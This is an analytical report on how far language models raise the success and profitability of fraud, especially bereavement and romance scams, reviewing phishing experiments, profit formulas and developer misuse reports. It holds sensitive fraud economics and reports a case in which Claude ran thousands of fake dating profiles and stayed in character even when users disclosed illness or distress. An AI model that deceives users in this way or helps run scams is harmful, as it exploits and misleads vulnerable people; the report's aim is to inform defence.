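The advantage may also be smaller by phone, where a language model would have to speak at about the same pace as a human. In related experiments on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, apparently because it could make many more factual claims in the same conversation. When they limited its messages to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it did no better than coached debaters. Participants were also poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive.

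For slow frauds such as romance scams, the main evidence is a small study, *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). Its 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners, one human and one a language model posing as human, and sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model. Some briefly doubted that it was human, and 20 of the 22 correctly identified it, but only after the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI. The share of messages sent to the model doesn't show whether people would send it an inheritance.

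### Why nobody has tested a false funeral bill

None of these experiments used a message about a death, a birth or a wedding.

| Experiment | Participants | Subject of the messages | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues | University employees | Academic invitations, a password reset, a staff survey | Clicks |
| Heiding and colleagues | People recruited around universities | A seminar, a research project, topics tailored to each person | Clicks |
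| Heiding and Lermen | Older volunteers | Offers and charity appeals | Clicks |
| *Engineered Persuasion* | American workers | Work tasks and staff notices | Ratings and stated intentions |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Paid online participants | A real charity | Donations from a £1 bonus |

The obstacle to testing phishing timed to deaths is largely ethical. A realistic test would mean sending recently bereaved people a false bill or a false accusation against the person they had lost. This would distress many of them whether or not they believed it, and explaining afterwards would be too late to prevent that. Asking for consent beforehand would protect them, but it would make the test less realistic because participants would be watching for false messages.

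Czybik and colleagues' justification for their experiment would not cover sending false funeral bills to widows. They did not ask employees for individual consent, and nobody could opt out, because the training was compulsory. They argued that the university would have sent phishing emails anyway, so personalizing them added little risk. They also checked every email by hand and removed four with unsuitable content. No institution routinely sends false funeral bills to widows as training, so a researcher who did so would create all of the risk.

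*Engineered Persuasion* avoided sending emails to real inboxes, even those of ordinary workers, because the emails would have deceived people using the names of their colleagues. It also excluded minors and other vulnerable groups. Rules that protect such people from experiments also leave researchers with less evidence about how to prevent fraud against them.

The ethical obstacle is much smaller for weddings and births. Engaged couples or new parents could agree to join a study about emails, as the older volunteers in California did, and a false message from a caterer would upset few of them for long. These experiments probably leave out both groups because researchers can more easily recruit through universities, employers and survey companies, and because phishing research is mostly about protecting organizations.

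A less harmful study could test whether people are easier to deceive in the weeks after a loss, without mentioning a death in the emails. Many employers already send simulated phishing emails to all their staff and know who has recently taken bereavement leave. An employer could send everyone the same ordinary emails, compare the click rates of recently bereaved staff with those of colleagues of similar age, and publish only totals. Any one company would have few recently bereaved staff, and staff might reasonably object to this use of their leave records. The study would also miss most widowed people over 65, who have retired.

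Until someone studies bereavement fraud directly, the existing experiments support only limited inferences about it. A message that mentions accurate personal details is likely to get more clicks than a generic one, and the Braunschweig results suggest that a few facts are enough. Obituaries are short, but their facts usually come from the family, so personalization probably also increases clicks on messages based on them, though the size of the effect could be quite different.

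However, the increase of about 1.8 times is a poor measure of how much a language model would help bereavement fraudsters. It compares personalized emails with generic ones, but these fraudsters, like the man who called Lisa Ann Motto, already tailored their stories without chatbots. Compared with emails tailored by humans, those tailored by models did worse in Braunschweig and about as well in the American trial. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that current models may do better than humans in a written conversation, at least when the cause is genuine.

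The experiments provide no evidence on whether grief makes people more likely to pay once they have responded. Suppose 1,000 bereaved people and 1,000 others received the same message and 100 in each group clicked, but 10 of the bereaved paid and only 2 of the others did. Every phishing experiment described here would have recorded the two groups as equally vulnerable.

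## The costs and returns of a fraud campaign with and without a language model

The phishing experiments measure clicks, but not the time an offender spends on people who respond and then never pay. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argued that these people largely determine whether a fraud is profitable. Emailing a stranger takes almost no work, but answering the stranger's questions for a fortnight takes a lot, and that work is wasted if the stranger sees through the story just before paying.

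### Replies that lead nowhere

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, divided people into viable targets, who would pay if an offender pursued them, and everyone else. Suppose a share *d* of the population is viable, each viable target brings a net gain *G*, and each failed attempt costs *C*. Pursuing everybody is profitable only if

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

If one person in 100 is a viable target, approaching everyone is profitable only if the gain from each victim is more than 99 times the cost of each failed attempt. Otherwise, the offender has to pick out the people who look promising, and will often pick wrongly.

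In one of Herley's examples, a victim brings in nine times what a failed attempt costs. Given one viable person, who would pay if targeted, and one non-viable person, the offender can tell which is which nine times out of ten. If one person in 10 is viable, the most profitable strategy reaches 82% of viable people. If only one in 100 is viable, it reaches 34%, and the rest are safe because finding them would cost more than they would bring in. A tenfold drop in the number of viable people therefore cuts the number of victims 24-fold.

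Herley's "Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?" argues that an unbelievable story saves the offender money. Most readers laugh at an email about a secret fortune in West Africa and delete it, so the few who answer are unusually likely to pay. A more believable story would attract more victims, but the offender would lose money on the extra people who replied and then backed out. Of the scam emails catalogued on one website, 51% named Nigeria and another 34% named some other West African country.

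Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* makes the fair objection that Herley had no data on which emails succeed. Most scam emails may come from beginners who copy an old format and earn little.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* gives better evidence of filtering, from interviews with 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficked people whom gangs had forced to work. Workers asked targets early on about their age, job, family and investments, and dropped those who had little money, seldom replied or remained suspicious. In one division of about 300 staff in Myanmar, 87% worked on making contact and building trust, so most of the labour went into conversation.

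Schneier and Raghavan (2023) applied Herley's argument to language models in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*. If software can keep up the conversation, a person who backs out costs the offender very little. The offender then no longer needs the absurd opening and can tell a subtler story that more people will believe.

In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), ten language models each played a seller who asks for a delivery fee on free furniture that never arrives. The 1,200 simulated conversations cost $18.12 in all, or about 1.5 cents each, including the models that played the buyers.

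These figures show how far the threshold in Herley's formula could fall. Suppose a victim brings in $136 and a person spends an hour on each reply at $2.25, the amounts Heiding and colleagues use in their calculation. About one reply in 60 then has to end in payment to cover the cost. At 1.5 cents per conversation, one in 9,000 would be enough.

The real change is probably smaller, because Squire's buyers were language models instructed to want the furniture, and those who paid typically did so by the third turn. A widow with questions about her husband's funeral might take much longer. A conversation that used 100 times as much computing would cost $1.51, two-thirds of the hour's wage. The compound insiders, interviewed from late 2024 into 2025, reported no full automation of the trust-building stage. They named cost as the main barrier, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than a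 language model.

The Nigerian story filters people by whether they reply. An obituary can do some of the filtering before the offender contacts anyone, because it identifies a small group who are expecting bills. If bereaved people pay more often, *d* is higher among them, and pursuing all of them by hand may already be profitable. Reducing the cost of conversation would then matter most for groups in which viable targets are rare.

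### Profit per target

Heiding and colleagues turned their estimate of revenue per message into one of profit by deducting the offender's costs. Their formula, in slightly simplified notation, is

profit per target = *m* × *p* × *q* − *C* − *w* × *t*

Here *m* is the payoff from one victim, *p* the click rate and *q* the conversion rate. *C* is now the fixed cost of one email, *t* the time the offender spends on one target, and *w* the hourly wage the offender could earn elsewhere. The formula deducts that wage, so "profit" means what the offender earns from fraud beyond what an ordinary job would pay.

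The article's formula for total cost has a misprinted minus sign before *C*, which would turn the expense of running the AI into a saving. The formula gives the published results only if *C* is added.

The table shows the middle case, which uses the median conversion rate from legitimate marketing and a wage of $2.25, the paper's estimate of the global average.

| | AI | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
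| Payoff from one victim | $136 | $136 |
| Click rate | 53.8% | 54.2% |
| Conversion rate | 2.35% | 2.35% |
| Expected revenue per target | $1.72 | $1.73 |
| Fixed cost per email | $0.05 | $0.01 |
| Working time per target | 1 minute ($0.04) | 30 minutes ($1.13) |
| Profit per target | $1.63 | $0.60 |
| Profit per hour | $98 | $1.20 |

The AI brings in no more money per target than the expert. It adds four cents of computing to each email but saves $1.09 of labour, so its whole advantage in this case comes from the time saved.

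The human expert's result depends heavily on the wage. At the average American wage of $34.55, writing emails by hand loses about $15.55 per target compared with an ordinary job, while using the AI still earns $1.09. In the 2024 version of the paper, Heiding and colleagues used a Russian wage of $5.47, and the expert lost money at that wage too.

The paper's best-known claim, that AI raises the profitability of phishing "by up to 50 times", probably comes from the hourly comparison. Heiding and colleagues do not say which two numbers they compared. In the table above, the ratio is about 80 per hour and 2.7 per target. At the highest conversion rate, the journal version gives $341.90 an hour for the AI and $9.40 for the expert, a ratio of 36. The same comparison in the 2024 version is the closest match, with $338.60 against $6.10, a ratio of about 55. If that is the source, the 50-fold increase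 is in earnings per hour of work at a low wage, and it could occur without any rise in the number of victims.

The hourly figure depends heavily on the assumption that the offender spends a minute on each email, although the paper also describes the system as needing no manual work. At 30 seconds per email, the hourly profit would double to nearly $200, but the profit per target would rise by only two cents.

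### The limited time after a death

Earnings per hour matter most when the offender has more possible targets than time to pursue them. This is usually the case after a death, because a false funeral bill is plausible for a few weeks at most. The table shows how long it would take to prepare tailored messages about 1,000 deaths, with one target per death.

| Method | Minutes per target | Hours per 1,000 deaths |
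|---|---|---|
| Human expert, as in the profit formula | 30 | 500 |
| Human author in Braunschweig | 7 | 117 |
| AI, with a person checking each email | 4.4 | 73 |
| AI alone | 1 | 17 |

One person working a 40-hour week could prepare 80 messages at 30 minutes each and would earn about $48 more than in an ordinary job. With the AI, the same person could cover all 1,000 deaths in under half the week and earn about $1,630 more, or 34 times as much extra, ignoring the cost of building the system. A gang with 13 workers could reach everyone by hand and would earn about $600 above wages, so the AI would multiply its profit by only 2.7.

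By this calculation, language models help offenders who work alone the most. A compound with hundreds of coerced workers already has enough people, which may be one reason its managers have been slow to replace them.

The table covers only the first message. At the click rates above, about 540 of every 1,000 targets would respond. If a person then spent 15 minutes on each of them, the follow-up would add 135 hours with either method. The total would be about 150 hours with the AI and 635 without it, so the AI's time advantage would shrink from 30-fold to about fourfold. To keep the larger advantage, an offender would have to automate the conversations as well, since they would take most of the time once the AI wrote the emails.

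### Break-even size

The profits so far leave out the cost of building the system. Heiding and colleagues spent about 260 hours building theirs. They valued that time at $62 an hour, the average wage of an American machine-learning engineer, for a total of $16,120. At a profit of $1.63 per target, an offender recovers this cost after about 9,900 targets. The break-even point falls to about 2,800 targets with the highest conversion rate from marketing and rises to about 45,900 with the lowest.

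An offender can reach the 9,900 people over many weeks, because the system remains usable after the first campaign and people die every day. Someone who contacted 500 families a week would recover the cost in about 20 weeks. The story is plausible for only a short time after each death. This limits how many people he can reach in that time, but it doesn't change the number needed to break even.

The AI needs more targets to out-earn a human expert than to recover its development cost. Its advantage is only $1.03 per target, so it overtakes the expert after about 15,600 targets. Heiding and colleagues write that AI is already more profitable at around 5,000, whatever the conversion rate, but this is not true in their own middle case. At 5,000 targets, the expert would have made nearly $3,000 above wages, and the AI would still be about $8,000 short of covering its development. The claim is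 probably left over from the 2024 version, which used a higher wage that made writing by hand look worse. However, the expert would need 2,500 hours to write to 5,000 people, well over a year of full-time work.

A life event could change these figures by making people more likely to pay. If it multiplied the conversion rate by 2.6, a generous estimate taken from the FTC survey, the rate would rise to 6.1%, the AI's profit would rise to $4.38 per target, and the break-even size would fall to about 3,700. If bereavement has no effect, as the Chicago cohort study would suggest, the break-even size would stay at 9,900.

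A higher conversion rate would help the human expert almost as much as it would help the AI. His profit would rise from $0.60 to $3.37 per target, a larger proportional increase than the AI's, but he would still earn about a dollar less per target. In this calculation, grief and language models don't multiply each other's effects. Bereavement makes each target worth more with either method, and the AI saves the same half-hour whether or not the target is bereaved.

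The estimated development cost is doubtful because it assumes an American engineer's wage for the programmer but $2.25 for the fraudster. If both earned $2.25, the system would cost $585 and the break-even size would be about 360. Few people with the necessary skills would work for so little, so the true figure probably lies between the two estimates. Heiding and colleagues write that doubling the cost would raise the break-even size only "modestly", but by their formula the break-even size would double.

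### What cheaper models change

Other researchers estimate that a tailored email costs no more than the four cents of computing in the formula. The system that Czybik and colleagues used in their 2026 field study cost about three cents per email. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* puts the cost of the writing alone at 0.2 to 0.4 cents. Most of the four cents therefore probably goes on searching for facts about the person, some of which an obituary supplies for free.

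Further price cuts would add little to the offender's profit. If the four cents fell to 0.4 cents, the profit per target would rise from $1.63 to $1.67. The table compares this with other changes to the middle case.

| Change | AI profit per target | Break-even size |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $1.63 | 9,900 |
| Models become ten times cheaper to run | $1.67 | 9,700 |
| The system costs a tenth as much to build | $1.63 | 990 |
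| Life events multiply the conversion rate by 2.6 | $4.38 | 3,700 |
| Banks stop half of the payments | $0.77 | 20,900 |
| Conversion rate falls to 0.6% | $0.35 | 45,900 |

The break-even size depends far more on the cost of building the system than on the cost of text, so tools that let an unskilled person build one quickly would matter more than cheaper text. Those tools would affect who can enter the business, but once the system exists, profit depends mainly on how many people pay.

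The most useful number for defenders is the break-even conversion rate, which is about 0.12% for the AI (one payment for every 840 clicks) and 1.54% for the human expert (one in 65). A fraud with a conversion rate between those two is profitable only with a language model. At the median conversion rate, an expert needs to take at least $89 from each victim to match an ordinary wage, while the AI needs to take only $7.

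Before language models, the work involved in fraud probably protected people from whom an offender could expect only a small sum. It can't have protected most families who receive false funeral bills, because those bills run to thousands of dollars. If families paid a $2,000 demand at the median rate, the formula would give $24.34 per family by hand and $25.20 with the AI, a difference of under 4%. If anything about the offender's costs protected those families, it was the limit on how many of them one caller could ring in a week.

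The low threshold also means banks and families have to stop a lot of fraud to make it unprofitable. Halving the number of payments that go through would double a campaign's break-even size, which might deter someone from starting. An offender who already had a working system would still make money until defenders stopped about 19 payments in 20.

Cheaper models help defenders more than these figures suggest, because a filter has to read every email, including the genuine ones. Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening 1,000 emails with a language model costs $3 to $9. At the lowest conversion rate, a phishing email is worth about 44 cents to its sender, so a filter that caught every one would pay for itself only if at least 0.8% to 2% of all emails were phishing. A tenfold fall in price would lower that threshold to 0.08% to 0.2%. The same fall would help the offender much less, because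 they already spend only four cents to earn $1.72.

### Weaknesses in the figures

The formula counts 30 minutes of the human expert's work for each recipient, as if the experts had researched and written to each person separately, but the click rate comes from a single email they sent to their whole group of about 25 people. Spread over 25 people, the half-hour comes to 72 seconds each, and the expert's profit rises to $1.68 per target, slightly more than the AI's. The expert's hourly profit becomes $84, close to the AI's $98.

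Heiding and colleagues chose the longer time because a single email that suits 25 researchers would not suit a large and varied audience. That is reasonable for most phishing, but recently bereaved families have a funeral in common, so one story about an unpaid bill fits nearly all of them, and the fraudster can take the names from the notice. For this kind of fraud the shorter time may be more accurate, which would leave the AI with little advantage in preparing messages.

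The Braunschweig field trial offers a second check, because its human author did research each person. With the trial's click rates (24.2% for the human and 10.4% for the AI) and seven minutes of human work per email, the formula gives the human $0.50 per target and the AI $0.24. The AI still earns more per hour, about $15 against $4, but its break-even size rises to about 66,000. BIFOLD emphasises that people can't write such emails at this scale or price. That is true, but at a low wage the extra clicks are worth more than the extra labour, so an offender with few targets and plenty of time would do better to write by hand. Using a leading model instead of the small ones would probably narrow the gap.

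The $136 payoff comes from an IT company's web page, which compiled figures from security vendors. It is an average across stolen passwords, ransomware and direct theft of money, and Heiding and colleagues think individual payoffs could range from $10 to over $10,000. The median loss that Americans reported to the FTC in 2024 was more than three times the $136, though people are presumably less likely to report small losses.

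The conversion rates are the least reliable input, because they come from sales of real products. Heiding and colleagues note that the true rate for fraud could be higher, if people who fall for an email are also easier to deceive later, or lower, if some of them notice the fraud after clicking.

The formula also assumes that a demand for $2,000 succeeds as often as one for $20, but the marketing figures suggest that larger sums succeed less often. The lowest conversion rate, 0.6%, is for real estate, and the highest, 7.9%, is for food and drink. If large false bills convert at the real estate rate, the $2,000 example above would bring in about $5.40 per family by hand and $6.40 with the AI. Both methods would still be profitable, but much less so.

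Heiding and colleagues also use the same conversion rate for people and software. If a language model is more persuasive once a conversation has begun, they have understated its advantage. In the week-long study in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, 46% of participants installed a harmless app that the AI recommended, and 18% installed one that a human partner recommended. The study was small, the two apps were different, and the human partners were university staff with six hours of training. Still, a difference of that size in how many victims pay would outweigh the AI's entire saving in labour. If the AI converted 2.5 times as many clicks as the expert, its profit would be about $4.20 per target, compared with the expert's $0.60.

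The formula also leaves out the work of collecting the money. Herley noted that criminals can steal passwords by the million, but emptying the accounts means recruiting and managing "mules", people who receive stolen money and pass it on. According to *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026), many mules don't know the money is stolen, because offenders recruit them through false job offers or romance scams. About 13 of every 1,000 targets pay in the middle case, so five hours of handling per victim would cost only 14 cents per target at the low wage. The share of the money that mules and launderers keep probably matters more. If they took half, the expert would earn less than an ordinary wage, but the AI campaign would still make $0.77 per target.

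Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that their profit estimates are probably too high because they leave out the time needed to turn a click into money. They also expect the largest profits to last only until people and companies adapt. The formula also leaves out the risk of prison, but this may matter little, since *Love, Lies, and Language Models* cites an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of the people behind romance-investment scams.

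Herley proposed making fraudsters waste effort by feeding them plausible targets who would never pay. Because victims become much harder to find as their share of targets falls, he calculated that a tenfold dilution could cut the number of victims a thousandfold. This defence weakens if software conducts the conversation, because an hour with a decoy then uses a few cents of computing instead of an hour of a person's time. Decoys could still work against the staff who take over at the end. Insiders from the compounds said that managers gave the final stage, when the victim sends the money, only to senior specialists because it was too important to automate.

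## Language models in frauds already observed

In early 2025, insiders from scam compounds told researchers that no gang had fully automated the slow work of winning a victim's trust. About a year later, an app studio in China had automated most of it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more than 20 dating apps that promised American users real people. Claude, Anthropic's language model, ran about three in four of the profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, at least 25,000 users talked with more than 4,700 of these fake profiles.

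The conversations contained about 2.36 million messages. People typing one message a minute would have needed about 350 eight-hour shifts every day to send them. The studio still paid gig workers to do what the model couldn't, such as appear on live video, and mixed their profiles with the others to make the apps seem genuine. Another company's model suggested replies for the workers to send.

Users paid for more messages with in-app coins, so the personas only had to keep them talking, which is much easier than persuading a widow to transfer her savings. The case therefore shows how much conversation a model can sustain, but not how much money it can get from one person.

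In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. The model's written reasoning identified the harm, but its replies stayed in character. Its instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single exchange revealed the payments or the deception.

### What other banned accounts did

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has found frauds that were less automated. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes two networks that very likely operated from Cambodia. One advertised an invented dating agency to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot posing as a receptionist greeted the men who clicked and sent them to Telegram, where staff using ChatGPT pressed them for larger and larger payments. The network also used ChatGPT to write daily reports with a "kill" value for each target,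 the sum the scammers hoped to take at the end.

The second network posed as law firms that recover money for fraud victims. Its members mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages, but they also forged lawyers' registration records and produced confidentiality agreements to discourage victims from seeking help elsewhere. Of the schemes OpenAI describes, this comes closest to life-event fraud because the story depends on a recent misfortune of the target's, though the misfortune is an earlier fraud rather than a death. The FBI had issued its own warning about the scheme, so OpenAI is not the only source, at least for the fraud itself.

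OpenAI's evidence on money is weak because it comes mainly from what the scammers typed, which OpenAI could not check. The dating scheme seemed to be taking thousands of dollars a day, and OpenAI thinks it was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. If it took $3,000 a day from 300 victims a month, the average victim lost about $300. OpenAI also made a conversion error, giving a demand for 20.5 million rupiah as $12,000 when it was worth about $1,200.

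Scam networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria apparently used ChatGPT for purposes including scripts, impersonation, translation and replies to victims, according to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that offenders fitted AI into their existing routines rather than building new ones around it. Google has also reported that hackers try to use its Gemini model, according to ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026).

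By February 2026 OpenAI had also concluded that AI-written content did not determine whether a scheme succeeded. In the dating case, the targeted advertisements seem to have mattered more. Someone sending a false funeral bill does not need to advertise, because the obituary already names the family.

AI developers want people to read these cases as evidence that they catch offenders and that their products do more good than harm. OpenAI has said that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. The comparison is weak evidence about harm, because one scammer's request can produce a script for thousands of calls, while a worried person's question usually concerns a single message.

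### Police assessments

Police bodies see more of the gangs than of the software they use. INTERPOL reported in June 2025 that criminals had trafficked people from 66 countries into online scam centres. It said gangs used AI to write false job advertisements that lure workers to the centres, and to make fake pictures for romance scams. Europol's 2025 assessment of organised crime also linked the growth of online fraud to AI.

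These assessments support the developers' accounts with evidence from other sources, since investigators learn about scam centres from rescued workers, arrests and national police forces. But they do not measure how many frauds involved a language model, or whether the gangs that used one took more money.

### How much phishing email models write

Email companies do publish percentages, but their estimates range from under 5% to nearly 90%. Most of these companies also sell protection against phishing.

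The most careful estimate of how much spam AI generates comes from researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, who worked with Barracuda, an email security company. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) explains that, because nobody can be certain whether a model wrote a particular email, the researchers started with emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which people had almost certainly written. Any of these that a detector flagged was a false alarm, so the researchers could calibrate the detectors before applying them to emails sent up to April 2025.

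By then models were writing 51% of spam but only 14% of business email compromise, in which the offender poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment, according to Security MEA's *Half of Emails In Spam Mailbox Were Generated By Email Scammers*. The lower figure is more relevant here because a false funeral bill resembles business email compromise much more than bulk spam. The study's lead author, Hao, told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly using AI to remove errors, not to change their strategies.

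Hoxhunt, which sells phishing training, found far less AI in 2025 and then a sudden jump. Its *Phishing Trends Report 2026* (2026) draws on emails that got past security filters and that employees reported. KnowBe4, another training company, counts campaigns involving any use of AI and reports the highest figure, according to The Register's *Most phishing now uses AI, says KnowBe4* (2026).

| Source | What it examined | Period | Share involving AI |
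|---|---|---|---|
| Barracuda and the universities | Spam | April 2025 | 51% |
| Barracuda and the universities | Business email compromise | April 2025 | 14% |
| Hoxhunt | Phishing that employees reported | January–November 2025 | Under 5% |
| Hoxhunt | Phishing that employees reported | December 2025 | 56% |
| Hoxhunt | Phishing that employees reported | January 2026 | 40% |
| KnowBe4, in The Register | Phishing campaigns | Six months to April 2026 | Nearly 86% |

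The estimates differ partly because they define AI use differently. "Some use of AI" could cover a translated sentence or a generated logo. Hoxhunt looks for visible signs such as descriptive comments in an email's code, emojis that emphasise an action, and overly polished language, according to SC Media's *AI phishing, malicious SVGs continues after surge over holidays* (2026). This method misses AI text without those signs and may wrongly flag emails from people who write formally.

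The December jump in Hoxhunt's data seems more likely to come from a few large senders adopting the same tool over the holidays than from thousands of offenders changing their habits in the same month. The fall to 40% in January fits that explanation, but two months of data are too few to tell.

Other high figures add little evidence. According to ITPro, the software company Kaseya took its figure of 83% from other "industry research". The email company AutoSPF quotes a 2025 passage in which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, wrote that AI-supported phishing "reportedly" made up more than 80% of observed social engineering. The word "reportedly" suggests that ENISA was also repeating someone else's count.

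A high share of emails also doesn't mean a high share of losses. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on AI-written phishing, cites reported losses of just over $10.3 million in 2025 from phishing that involved language models. That is about 1% of the losses the FBI linked to AI that year.

### Real phishing is rarely personal

In the experiments, accurate personal details raised click rates, but captured emails contain few such details. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* sampled 6,000 emails that people had reported to an anti-phishing organisation since September 2023 and used language models to classify them. The models labelled 3,937 as spear phishing, and their labels matched those of two human reviewers on 198 of 200 test emails.

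Yet those 3,937 emails scored only 8.6% for personalization, while the emails the researchers generated from people's social media posts scored between 75% and 92%. Most of the captured emails would not count as spear phishing if the term required facts about the recipient. They seem to have targeted customers or employees of a particular organisation.

Hoxhunt similarly took offenders' mistakes as a sign that AI had not yet mastered personalization. Many emails still had an unfilled placeholder where the name of the victim's company should have been, and these errors did not become rarer in 2025. But an unfilled placeholder is a fault in a mailing template, and such faults are much older than chatbots. It shows that the sender was careless, which tells us little about what a model could have written.

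Both sources depend on recipients reporting the emails. In *Engineered Persuasion*, recipients were least likely to report the most detailed messages, so the best-tailored frauds may be missing from these collections. Even so, if offenders had been sending personalized messages on the scale the models allow, the collections should contain more of them.

### Do gangs that buy AI tools earn more?

*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (Burns Koven, 2026), given to the US Senate, compares scams that had paid Chinese sellers of AI tools in cryptocurrency with scams that had no such payments on record. Burns Koven is head of cyber threat intelligence at Chainalysis, a company that sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency and can see payments but not messages.

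| | Scams with payments to AI sellers | Other scams |
|---|---|---|
| Average takings per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 |
| Median takings per day | $4,838 | $518 |
| Average transfers received per day | 35.1 | 3.89 |

Scam operations that bought AI tools took in about 4.5 times as much per operation as those that did not. Burns Koven inferred that AI lets scammers handle more victims at once and makes the larger scams more persuasive. The number of transfers fits the first inference, but the second has little support. Dividing daily takings by daily transfers gives about $138 per transfer with AI tools and $133 without. This comparison is rough because it mixes a median with an average, but it gives no sign that buyers of AI tools received larger payments.

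The figures also don't show that AI caused the difference. A gang with hundreds of workers can afford software that a beginner can't, and it would take more money even without that software. According to the same testimony, scams that bought phishing kits (ready-made sets of false web pages) took 688 times as much as others, and scams that bought social media accounts in bulk took 238 times as much. If the purchases caused those gaps, a phishing kit would be worth about 150 times as much to a criminal as AI. More likely, all three purchases are signs of a professional gang.

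These sellers offer face-swapping and deepfake software as well as language models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of text. It can also count AI users as non-users, because a scammer who pays for a chatbot by card, or uses a free one, leaves no trace of it in cryptocurrency records. That error would make it hard to tell whether the true gap between users and non-users is larger or smaller than the measured one.

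The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* interpreted Chainalysis's figures as showing that AI-equipped gangs were "converting more" of the people they reach. Chainalysis counted payments but not the people who refused to pay, so its data can't give a conversion rate. The article's argument that AI has lifted the limit that staffing put on long frauds is better supported, and the Chinese dating apps are direct evidence of it.

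### One experiment, repeated many times

Microsoft (2025), which sells security software, wrote in its annual review of digital threats that AI-automated phishing emails achieved a click rate of 54%, compared with 12% for standard ones, and that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. These are the most widely repeated numbers about AI and phishing, but they did not come from observing criminals.

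All three numbers match those from the experiment by Heiding and colleagues on 101 volunteers, and Microsoft cites a reference for the passage rather than describing its own measurement. The figures almost certainly come from that experiment, so they are not independent evidence. The 50-fold increase was calculated rather than observed.

The ratio of 4.5 measures the advantage of a good email over a bad one, because the experiment's human experts did as well as the AI and the 12% came from a spam email. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* instead presented it as a comparison between AI and human phishing, and said that most of the data in Microsoft's review came from the company's 2025 financial year. On a summary page for the same review, Microsoft (2025) put the advantage of AI phishing at three times rather than 4.5.

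The 54% figure comes from about 25 volunteers, and the much larger Braunschweig trial found a rate of about 10%. A reader who sees the 54% in a corporate review and then in several news articles could easily mistake it for a well-established fact about real attacks.

### Mass-produced obituary pages

The clearest link between AI and public death notices is a business that publishes web pages about people who have just died, to attract friends and relatives searching for their names. Software writes or rewrites the text from whatever is already online. The operators usually don't ask mourners for money and earn it from advertising instead. In 2024 the security company Secureworks described such pages sending visitors to adult sites or false virus warnings, which can earn the operator a commission.

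Obituary copying predates chatbots. In 2019 the Federal Court of Canada ordered the company Afterlife to pay $20 million for taking families' obituaries and photographs and posting them on a site that sold advertisements, flowers and virtual candles. Language models have made it cheap to produce a new text about each death, even when the operator knows almost nothing about the person.

In December 2023, friends of the American writer Brian Vastag read online that he and Beth Mazur had both died. Mazur had died, but Vastag was alive. The Verge reported in February 2024 that the false notices had risen to the top of Google's results. Close family usually know the truth, so the people most likely to be misled are old friends, former colleagues and distant relatives trying to find out what happened or when the funeral is. Families also suffer, because they have to correct false accounts of the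 death while they arrange the funeral.

Google responded in March 2024 with a general ban on "scaled content abuse", the mass production of pages mainly to rank in search results, whether people or software write them. It expected this and earlier changes to cut low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 40%. That forecast covered all searches, so it doesn't show how many false obituaries disappeared.

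Unlike a false funeral bill, an obituary page may earn only pennies from each reader, so it is worth publishing only if writing it costs almost nothing. Cheap text therefore matters most in the life-event fraud that takes the least from each person.

### Cloned voices

In March 2023 the FTC warned that scammers could clone a person's voice from a short recording and use it to call a relative, pretending to be that person in trouble. Burns Koven lists voice cloning among the tools that criminal suppliers sell. How often offenders use it is much harder to establish, because victims of this scam believed they recognised a grandson's voice long before cloning existed. A frightened person who hears someone crying will imagine the resemblance.

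KnowBe4 (2025) reported that 77% of the phone numbers in phishing emails led to AI-generated voices. These voices may have worked like an automated switchboard rather than imitating real people. Hoxhunt had not seen voice or video deepfakes used on a mass scale by early 2026, according to SC Media.

Voice cloning would add little to the most common bereavement fraud. Lisa Ann Motto had no reason to know how her funeral home's staff sounded, so any calm and plausible voice would do. In family-emergency scams, the scammer usually invents the crisis, so the scam doesn't depend on a real event in the target's life.

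### Choosing people by a recent death, birth or marriage

No developer, police body or security company has yet shown offenders using language models to pick out people at scale by a recent death, birth or marriage. In the documented schemes, offenders choose their targets in other ways. The Indonesian network selected men by their interests, and another network, which OpenAI closed in 2025, looked for American men in their forties in medical jobs who posted about golf. The false law firms sought people who had already lost money. In the obituary business, mourners become targets by searching for a name.

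Each step of such a scheme has appeared in at least one case. Anthropic (2025) describes an offender who used AI to analyse logs of stolen data and profile the victims. In 2026 it described an Iranian-linked operator who used Claude to build a tool that profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, although this operator started from an existing list and was seeking intelligence rather than money. Burns Koven testifies that criminal suppliers sell lists of potential targets with names and phone numbers. She doesn't mention lists that mark recent widows, though a buyer might want one.

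The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that nobody does this, partly because of how developers choose what to publish. Anthropic presents its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse, and a man who asks a chatbot to improve his script for calling widows is not notable or novel. In a separate study of hacking, Anthropic analysed only the 832 banned accounts that had enough detail for a thorough assessment, and an offender who sends one innocent-looking request leaves very little detail.

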